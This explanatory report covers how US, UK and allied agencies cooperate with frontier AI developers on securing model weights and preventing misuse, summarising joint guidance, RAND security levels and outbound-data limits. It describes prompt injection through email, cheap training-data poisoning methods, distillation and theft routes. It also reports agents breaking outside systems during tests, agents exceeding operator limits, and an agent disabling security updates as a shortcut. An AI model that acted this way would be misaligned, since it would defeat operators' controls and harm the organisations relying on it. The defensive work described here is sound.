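# How governments and AI developers have cooperated on cybersecurity and biosecurity

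## The agencies, the developers and what they are protecting

Since 2023, national security agencies, mainly in the United States and Britain, have worked with frontier AI developers on cybersecurity and biosecurity. These developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the limit of current capability. Both sides want to protect the most capable models from theft and sabotage, and to stop people from using them to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Almost all of this cooperation is voluntary, and much of it happens in private.

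Governments and AI developers each have things the other lacks. Intelligence agencies follow foreign hacking groups and sometimes learn a group's targets before it attacks. They also employ people who break into foreign networks and know which defences slow intruders down and which pass an audit but do little to stop them. Government weapons laboratories know which steps in building a weapon are hard. Much of that knowledge is classified, so a developer trying to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon often cannot lawfully see the facts it needs to check the model's answers.

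Developers have the models, including unreleased ones, and logs of what users typed and what the models replied. When a group repeatedly asks a chatbot for help with malicious code, the developer may notice the account but not know who is behind it, and an agency that knows the group well may not know that it uses a chatbot.

### Model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. When a user sends a question, software turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. The developer sets the weights during training by running the model on an enormous amount of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly to improve the output. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

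Training an AI model produces a file that is easy to copy. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would still need costly chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it. The developer could not see how the thief used the copy, limit that use or switch the copy off.

The weights are also stored in several places. During training, the computing cluster regularly saves versions of the model so that training can resume after a crash. Once the model is in service, the machines that answer users' questions (inference servers) hold working copies in memory, and a popular model needs many of these machines. Some belong to cloud hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose own employees maintain the hardware. Staff laptops seldom hold an entire frontier model, but they do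 hold the passwords and keys to the systems that do. The developer has to guard all of these places, including some that another company runs, because an intruder needs only one weak point.

### Theft, misuse and models that exceed their limits

Theft of the weights is the oldest of the three dangers that the cooperation addresses. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had this danger in mind when it set up its AI Security Center in 2023. According to Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*, an NSA study had by then identified the theft and sabotage of models as a major national security challenge. A saboteur tampers with the weights, or with the data used to train the model, so that the model later fails or misbehaves. In distillation, someone copies a model's abilities without touching its weights, by asking it a very large number of questions through its public interface and training another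 model on the answers.

The second danger is misuse of a model that the developer has put on the market. The attacker opens an account like any other customer and asks for help with a computer intrusion or a pathogen. To prevent this, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter out dangerous questions and answers, and restrict who may use the most capable versions. Developers and the agencies test these safeguards by red-teaming, which means attacking a system, such as a model or a company network, with permission in order to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. A red team testing a model usually tries to find out both what the model can do with its safeguards off and how much effort it takes to get the same help with them on. In remarks carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force unit, Gen. Timothy Haugh, who directed the NSA in 2024, addressed the first two dangers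 together, speaking of protecting intellectual property and of defending models so that people use them properly.

The third danger, which can arise without a thief or a malicious customer, became prominent only in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the US agencies are concerned about agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine the rules, controls or safeguards their operators have set.

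These dangers call for different defences. Filters on a public service don't stop someone who has stolen the model's weights and runs them on his own machines. Guarding the data centre helps protect the weights, but it won't stop a customer with a plausible cover story from misusing the service. Defences against outside attackers will miss an agent that exceeds its limits, because it starts out inside the network, often with working credentials.

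### Who does what

In the United States, several agencies with quite different cultures do this work. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Gen. Paul Nakasone, then its director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). He wanted the centre to use the agency's foreign intelligence insights in its advice on AI security. The NSA's page for the centre, now headed *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines the mission as the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. A frontier developer's commercial network falls outside both areas unless the company is also a defence supplier, which helps explain why the NSA works with developers as partners and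 does not supervise them.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian counterpart. It defends civilian government networks and works with the private companies that run essential services such as power, water and hospitals. It has also held rehearsals with AI companies. In CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, officials and companies talked through an imagined security incident involving AI, and in the second exercise they tested a draft handbook for working together on a real one.

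Most developers, however, deal first with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026). CAISI's staff sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of what models can do, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

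A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to draw on classified information that CAISI does not handle. The Department of Energy handles it through its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), assigned unclassified testing to the Safety Institute and nuclear and radiological testing to the Energy Department, and told the NSA to build a capacity for classified tests of offensive cyber skills. The plan for biology and chemistry was less settled. Biden told the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the Safety Institute to write a roadmap for classified tests, and gave the Energy Department 270 days to start a pilot project. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, but CAISI's current duties still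 limit it to unclassified testing.

Britain's arrangement is simpler. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests frontier models with the developers' agreement and is not a regulator. The National Cyber Security Centre, the public-facing arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations of all kinds on defending their networks and helps them when an attack succeeds.

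On 29 September 2026, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). The full text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the new term and leaves earlier documents unchanged. Nearly everything these bodies published before that date carries the old names.

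### Five kinds of cooperation

What passes between agencies and developers falls into five kinds, which differ a good deal in how much an outsider can see.

| Kind | What passes between the two sides | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Published advice | Agencies write guidance on securing or testing models, sometimes with developers' comments on a draft | The guidance, but seldom whether a given company follows it |
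| Threat intelligence | Agencies warn of an attacker or a method; developers pass on signs of suspicious use | Little, unless one side publishes a summary |
| Joint testing | A developer gives an agency access to a model; the agency returns its findings | Whatever the developer or the agency chooses to release |
| Direct technical help | Agency specialists work on a particular company's network, buildings or staff vetting | Almost nothing |
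| Notification | One side tells the other about a specific incident or discovery | What either side later discloses |

At a workshop in May 2026, NIST distinguished threat intelligence from notification by their form. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments aimed at prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body about a qualifying event. Information sharing can be useful even if each message is vague, but incident reporting requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as an incident and who must be told.

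Joint testing is the most documented form of cooperation, but only part of the record is public. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, reviewed NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

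### What "voluntary" means

The cooperation began on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced commitments from seven companies, which Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red-team new models for biological and cyber risks, among others, to share information with governments about dangerous capabilities, and to limit access to unreleased weights to staff who needed it for their jobs. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110,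 which gave federal agencies much broader instructions on AI. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Soon afterwards he issued an order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that called for a new plan and a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The new plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) came out that July. It dropped much of the earlier language about safety but kept a surprising amount of the security work. Officials were to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, set up a centre for sharing information about threats to AI systems, and add AI to the government's routines for responding to cyber incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks.

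Cooperation between agencies and developers has stayed voluntary through these policy changes. No law requires developers to take part or punishes them for declining or leaving later. Describing CAISI's role in 2025, Lutnick said "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, also disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The Congressional Research Service warned that gaps in coverage could open if major developers declined to join, if the criteria for which models count were too narrow, or if reviews were too short to find the risks.

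A company with no legal duty to cooperate can still feel pressure to do so. The government is a large customer, and in a memorandum of the same month, NSPM-11, Trump told military and intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) lists this instruction among its key points. The clause is about how AI suppliers treat the government as a buyer, and refusing a security briefing would not obviously trigger it, but a company that sells to the Pentagon has to think about both relationships. Governments can also compel companies directly. The Congressional Research Service noted that by July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

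Cooperation also carries security risks for developers. Agencies may ask probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that government systems full of such details would attract attackers. A developer that opens its models to the agencies also gains no right to help in return, such as a warning of an attack they expect. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes its offer of security partnerships to "willing" companies dependent on available funds, and under its closing provisions it creates no benefit that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

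## Published government guidance on securing AI systems

Published advice is the only one of the five kinds of cooperation that anyone can read in full. Four joint documents, issued between November 2023 and May 2026, show how it has developed. In them, the American and British agencies and their allies give voluntary advice on how to build, install and run an AI system so that intruders can't easily steal it, tamper with it or turn it against its owner.

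### The four documents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023, four months after the White House commitments, with CISA and 21 other agencies, including ones in Chile and Singapore. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft are among the listed contributors, but Amazon and Meta, which had also signed the commitments, are not. In its announcement, CISA (2023) presented the guidelines as a complement to the commitments. The guidelines were mainly for companies building products on hosted models or on models they reach through an application programming interface (API). Besides ordinary intrusions, the agencies addressed attacks that corrupt training data, slip hostile instructions into a model's input, or copy a model by querying it. They told companies to work out the likely attacks before building anything,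 to limit what an AI component can do to other systems, to make the safest settings the default, and to red-team a model before release.

Five months later, the NSA's AI Security Center published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024) with CISA, the FBI and four allied agencies. The guidance is for organisations that run a model someone else has built, on their own premises or in a private cloud. It does not cover customers who use a service that another company operates. In its press release, NSA (2024) named defence companies and owners of national security systems as the intended readers. The agencies expected skilled attackers to combine AI-specific techniques with standard hacking methods. They advised readers to assume that an intruder is already inside the network, to hire outside testers, and to put the person responsible for the organisation's cybersecurity in charge of the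 AI system's security too.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers how to protect the data used to train and run AI models. NSA and other agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI daily, including federal agencies, defence suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure. It warns about bad data from outside suppliers, deliberate poisoning, and drift, in which the inputs slowly change until the model no longer fits them. Its ten recommendations include recording where each piece of data came from, having whoever changes a dataset digitally sign the new version, and wiping drives before reusing them.

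*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the newest of the four, is for organisations that design, build, install or operate AI agents, particularly in government and critical infrastructure. ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency, wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres. The risks they describe include agents with too much access, faults that spread from one agent to another, and actions that nobody can trace to a cause. They also warn that an agent may find a harmful shortcut by itself. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Their instructions include giving each agent its own identity, keeping its permissions to the minimum and expanding its role in stages.

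The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their observation, at the start of the same document, that agents increasingly support critical work in infrastructure and defence. The document advises against using agents for such work in only one sentence, but gives operators who already do so many pages of guidance on doing it more safely.

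### One model through deployment

The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners is for organizations that run another firm's AI model on their own servers, such as an electricity company that wants a language model to answer its engineers' questions. The other documents cover some of the steps such a company would need to take.

**Obtaining and checking the file.** The NSA advises the company to require a threat model from the developer, which describes who might attack the system and how, and to consider security requirements when drafting the contract. Some model formats can carry program code along with the weights, and that code may run when software opens the file. UK NCSC therefore advises companies to treat imported weights as untrusted code and to open them in an isolated environment. To check whether anyone altered the file in transit, the company computes its hash, a short string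 derived from the whole file. Changing even one weight gives a different string. If the company's string matches the one the developer supplied, the company has the file the developer released, but a match doesn't rule out flaws that were there before the developer computed the hash. The NSA also recommends scanning models for malicious code with approved tools "if and when available", which suggests that such tools were still immature in 2024.

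**Storing the weights.** The NSA recommends that the company encrypt the weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device designed to make keys hard to extract. The company should store the weights in a closely guarded part of the network, give access to only a few privileged users, and require two people for sensitive operations. It should also disable any communication hardware it doesn't need and protect against side channels, such as a machine's power use or radio emissions, which can reveal secrets to an attacker. Encryption protects a stored copy well but is much less effective for a running model, because the processors normally need the weights in readable form. An intruder who takes over the server that answers the engineers' questions may therefore not need the keys.

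**Restricting the interface.** Every person or program that queries the model should have to prove its identity, and the connection should be encrypted. The NSA adds that the interface should return only the data the task requires. If the engineers need only a written answer, for instance, the interface should not also return the probabilities the model gave to each possible word, because an attacker could use them to infer things about the training data or to train a copy of the model. The company should also check incoming text for malicious content.

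**Logging.** The agencies want records of inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and errors, with automatic alerts. A long run of rapid or repetitive questions may mean that someone is probing the model. The logs can contain confidential material from the engineers' questions, so the UK's NCSC tells companies to protect them as sensitive data, and the NSA advises keeping backups that nobody can alter. In later advice on data, the NSA says that an abrupt change in inputs or results suggests an attack, while a slow one suggests drift. This is only a rule of thumb, since an attacker could also work slowly.

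The company has to patch the operating system, drivers and other software around the model as usual. A new version of the model needs more work, because it may behave differently even on questions the old one handled well. The NSA tells the company to run a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before switching over, and to keep the last good version ready in case the new one fails. When the company retires a model, it should destroy the files and keys so that they can't be recovered.

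If the company later lets the model act as an agent, permissions matter much more. ASD's ACSC and its partners imagine an agent that installs software updates and has broad access to the company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it complies and destroys evidence of an intrusion. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs, holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and issuing credentials that expire when the job is done. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

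### What is particular to AI

Much of this guidance, such as encryption, strong logins, network separation and prompt patching, would protect any valuable computer system. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the first guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions". The same year, Duo, a security company, found mostly typical advice on secure software with some additions for AI. The agencies would probably agree, since in the 2026 document they describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and urge organisations to protect them within their existing security programmes. That is sensible because a thief with an administrator's password doesn't need special knowledge of AI.

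Three threats need different treatment. The first is a tampered model file. Programmers can compare two versions of an ordinary program line by line and usually see what a change does. Comparing two sets of weights shows which numbers differ but very little about how the model will behave. Defenders therefore have to rely on access controls to prevent tampering, hashes to detect it, and tests of the model's behaviour after any change.

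Poisoned training data is harder to catch, because the damage may be done before a model exists. NSA and its partners describe two cheap methods. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on them have expired. An attacker can buy one of these domains and replace its pictures, so that anyone who downloads the collection later gets different images from those its curator saw. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains to poison a collection would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in some. The other method exploits the fact that Wikipedia publishes a copy of its contents twice a month at known times. An attacker can make a false edit just before the copy is made, so that it enters the dataset before volunteers can correct it. According to an industry analysis the agencies cite, this could affect as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia.

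The curator can guard against lapsed domains by recording a hash of each picture, so that the downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them. These remedies don't work for text and pictures gathered directly from the open web, because no trusted original exists. For that data, the agencies suggest accepting a picture's caption only if the same pair appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them. They concede that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data at this scale and call the work a "best-effort endeavor". They also advise customers to consider requiring model suppliers to certify formally that their systems are free of known compromised data. This would help somewhat, but it wouldn't cover poisoned data that nobody had found.

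The third threat, prompt injection, works on a finished model. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, so it can mistake one for the other. In an example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an agent that monitors email reads a phishing message containing an attacker's instructions and downloads malware. The attacker doesn't have to break into the network first, because the agent is supposed to read incoming mail. The agencies recommend filters that look for hostile instructions and a clear order of priority among the texts the model receives, but they say that controls on input only partially reduce the risk. Limiting what the agent can do gives stronger protection. An email agent that can't download or run programs can't install malware, though an injected instruction could still make it give a bad summary.

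### Uptake and the path to requirements

Unclassified advice can reach more organizations than a private briefing, and the agencies need to write it only once. A water company in New Zealand can read it as easily as a Pentagon contractor. Companies can also come under pressure to follow the advice even if the agencies didn't make it mandatory, because a customer can copy an instruction into a contract, and an insurer or a court can ask why a company ignored it. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, predicted that compliance expectations would rise and advised companies to keep "defensible records of risk mitigation".

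Standards bodies also publish guidance on AI security. ASD's ACSC refers its readers to a British government code of practice for AI security and to baseline requirements from ETSI, a European standards organisation. In the United States, federal agencies must protect their own systems with controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which can be adapted to a particular kind of system through an overlay. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned overlays: for users of generative models, users of predictive models (which forecast or classify), operators of single agents, operators of several agents working together, and AI developers. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes to link the developers' overlay to existing guidance on secure software and on preventing misuse of models. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases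 Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the overlays are meant to complement a draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI.

NIST's work on the overlays has been slow. It planned to release a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it circulated an annotated outline for predictive AI, which does not cover a frontier developer's chatbot (NIST, 2026). The project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists no later draft. NIST also tells organisations that they may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so a finished overlay would not by itself bind a private company.

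It is unclear how many organisations follow the joint guidance. The four documents set up no register, certificate or inspection to show this, and a company that claims to follow them doesn't have to prove it. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* predicts that organisations will adopt the 2026 advice, but Forrester is a consultancy promoting its own framework for doing so. The 2023 contributor list is also weak evidence, because a company can comment on a draft without protecting its own servers well.

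The documents are also so general that compliance is hard to judge. UK NCSC tells companies to apply "appropriate" access controls, and two firms with very different defences could both claim to comply. Parts of the advice have also dated quickly, despite being so broad. In 2023 the agencies devoted one item in a long list to AI components that take actions; by 2026 there was a separate document on agents. Less than three months later, ASD (2026) issued further advice on using agents in cyber defence, and again told organisations to keep a way to interrupt or halt them.

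### How much it helps a frontier developer

This advice is most useful to companies installing their first model, which may not have considered that a model file can run code or that an email can contain instructions their software will follow. Frontier developers already know this, and their employees may have helped write the guidance.

The developer's own security problem is also much larger. The electricity company can put one copy of a model in a vault and give a few administrators access. The developer has many working copies, and its researchers need to work with new versions every day. Requiring two people for every access would be a serious burden, and the agencies don't explain how to reconcile that rule with the pace of research. They also don't say which measures would stop a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 they told readers to adjust the advice to the attackers they expect,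 so the developer has to estimate what a hostile state can do. RAND's security levels address that question more directly, because they grade defences by the attacker they should withstand.

The agencies surely know more than they publish, but attackers read public guidance too. A document that named the defences a particular foreign service can't get past would help the developer, but that service could also use it to decide where to concentrate its efforts. The most useful advice for a frontier developer is therefore likely to be advice the agencies can only give privately.

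Customers can still use the public guidance to put some pressure on developers. The UK NCSC argues that suppliers should take responsibility for security because users usually can't see or understand the risks in what they buy. A large government customer that insists on a threat model, file hashes and evidence about training data may well get them, while a small company will probably have to accept the standard terms. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA addressed frontier developers directly in ten voluntary incident practices, which ExecutiveGov reported. Those practices cover agents that break their operators' limits during training and testing, but not the theft of weights by a foreign state.

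## Protecting model weights from theft by states

A foreign intelligence service can spend years on a single target, recruit an employee, or tamper with equipment before a supplier delivers it. Most companies never have to plan for such an opponent, and until recently AI developers had no common way to describe how well prepared they were. RAND, an American research organisation, offered one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security employees of frontier developers and six government specialists in information security.

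### Attackers and their routes

RAND grades individual operations rather than the countries behind them. A state may run a routine operation against one company and a top-priority one, which is much harder to stop, against another. The lowest of the five classes, OC1, covers amateurs. OC2 covers professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once. OC3 covers large criminal groups and industrial spies. It also includes a company's own disgruntled employees, because RAND judged that stopping them would take a similar investment. OC4 covers routine operations by leading state hacking groups, and the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 of these a year.

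OC5 covers the few operations that those countries prioritize most. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) compare such an operation to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for several years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could obtain model weights, sorted into nine groups. Many are familiar to any security department, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password, or finding a forgotten copy of the file on a badly guarded server. Others involve no hacking in the usual sense. An attacker could bribe or blackmail an employee, pick up electronic emissions from outside the building, or break in. The most extreme is a military takeover. Five of the 38 are specific to AI, including distillation.

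RAND found a real case for most of the routes, though not necessarily one involving an AI company. It accepted a few others because several experts reported attacks that had never become public, and readers cannot check those accounts. The experts then helped to score how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. Eight routes were rated probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that had prepared only for criminals would have little reason to block them.

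The scores for states are the least certain. Experts broadly agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but they disagreed about side channels and about whether states have large stocks of software flaws that no one else knows about. RAND thought its estimates could well be too low, because many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

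### The five levels

Each security level matches one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Encrypted weights, a log of who opened them, a second login factor |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | Weights on servers only, outside penetration tests, security staff on call at all hours |
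| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine state operations (OC4) | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

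RAND calls for many independent layers of defense at its highest security level because a state may know secret ways through several of them. A layer is independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed.

Moving from SL2, which doesn't deal with insiders, to SL3 changes how the company's own people work. SL3 lets at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work on an isolated network with direct access to them. Some of the experts wanted access limited to the low tens of people in total, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

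At SL4 the company stops relying on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which protects the weights while the model is running and they must be decrypted. The chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that runs only approved code. In 2024 the version for AI chips was immature and did not protect against attacks on the chip itself. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. For instance, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection.

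RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, its highest security level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Developers have to keep a model online for the public to use it, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

The lists for SL4 and SL5 are compromises between experts who disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presented the levels as information for security teams and said explicitly that they were not a complete standard. The levels also cover only the weights. RAND later drew up a matching scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques that make a model good. These are harder to contain because they are spread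 across code, messages and people's memories, and a spy can learn them without moving a large file.

### Work towards SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out how a company could meet the highest security level in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that the group has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the group's first draft standard, thank OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but add that these people don't necessarily endorse all of it.

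The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The developer would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the machines that read the weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves" and run only tested and signed code. Researchers would work in the wider network and send requests to the enclaves.

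Each enclave would have to fit in a single building, and staff would carry any large amount of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this might be unworkable for developers that spread one training run over several data centres.

A network with no outside connection can't serve the public either. Thiergart and colleagues are considering a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model would be worth more used internally than sold as a product. That may prove right, but it leaves open how to protect a model that a company also sells to millions of people.

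In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach that level faster. Nevo expects AI models to help less well-funded attackers too. If so, each level will require more protection over time, because a criminal group with a good model may be able to do what only a state could do in 2024.

### What developers say about their own level

Developers' early statements about securing weights were general. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI explained that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models through an API so that the weights stayed under control. This explanation covered customer access but not how hard the weights would be to steal.

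In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker went through RAND's security levels and then gave a personal estimate, which they said was "of course not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become rarer. Keeping weights on a laptop does not meet even SL2.

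Companies have since published more about their security targets. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protection for the weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. That is close to the purpose of SL3, although Anthropic used its own scale. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommended RAND levels for models that pass certain capability thresholds, with the highest recommendation for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tied security controls to its own capability grades, High and Critical. These documents give targets and commitments, so a company can recommend SL4 for a future model while its present systems are well below that level. None of the companies claimed in these documents that it could stop a top-priority state operation.

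### Limiting outbound data

Anthropic's May 2025 security measures included early controls on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. This defence relies on weights being much larger than most secrets. A password is a few bytes long and can leave a network in an instant, whereas a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte.

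Copying the file out over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about 2.2 hours, so an intruder could finish in one evening. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft would take about 116 days, giving the security team much longer to notice a steady stream of unexplained data.

RAND's SL4 is much stricter. RAND suggests limiting the total data that leaves the protected machines in a year to, say, 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For the one-terabyte model, that means 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second, so copying all the weights would take 20 years. The limit has to be in the hardware, for example in a cable that can't carry more, because an intruder who controls the machines could change a software setting. Thiergart and colleagues also rely on a hardware cap, because it still works when every alarm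 has failed.

Such limits also restrict legitimate answers, which use the same connection. At about six bytes per English word, a limit of 1.6 kilobytes per second allows some 260 words a second across all users, enough for only a handful of chatbot replies at a time. The looser limit of 100 kilobytes per second would allow about 17,000 words a second, which might suit a research team but not a popular product. A developer can save capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, as the SL5 draft suggests, or add capacity by running more protected sites. But if each of 20 sites could send out 5 per cent of the weights in a year, an attacker who controlled them all could collect a full copy in that time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought them ineffective and very damaging to normal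 work.

A thief can also shrink the file by storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually makes the model somewhat worse but would cut the 116 days to 58. A network limit doesn't stop someone in the room from attaching a fast portable drive, which could copy the whole terabyte in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. RAND's SL4 therefore also bans devices near the machines and requires enough guarding that one or two people can't reach the machines without further approval. The network limit also doesn't prevent someone from stealing a training method, which may fit on a page, or from distilling the model through answers it is meant to give.

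### What the government offered in June 2026

Some of these defences depend on things that only a government has. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25. NSM-25 was issued to carry out an instruction in Executive Order 14110 (AGORA's copy), and it had already told agencies to give developers timely information about cyber threats and foreign spying. Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI into government faster. Government Executive (2026) linked it to a growing view in the White House that the security agencies were too slow to adopt frontier models.

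In Section 4(c), which deals with protecting the models, Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, acting through its AI Security Center, 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. He mentioned distillation as one of the threats. The White House text lists six kinds of help that a partnership "may include", so an agency could sign one that offered only one or two.

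Governments can give AI developers threat intelligence. A company can watch its own network and buy reports from security firms, but it can't lawfully break into a foreign spy service to read its plans. The NSA can, and it may find out that someone is about to approach a particular employee. To receive such a warning, the company may need staff with security clearances, who will then know things they can't tell the company's engineers. The agencies will probably want information in return, such as logs of suspicious activity, which may contain customers' data.

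Joint red-team exercises would let a company test itself against something closer to a real state attack. The company can hire former government hackers, but they can't use the classified tools and knowledge from their old jobs. The drawback is that the NSA, which breaks into networks as part of its work, would see in detail where the company is weak. Trump's phrase, "joint AI red-team exercises", could also mean attacks on the models themselves, in which case the company would be giving the agencies access to its models as well as its network.

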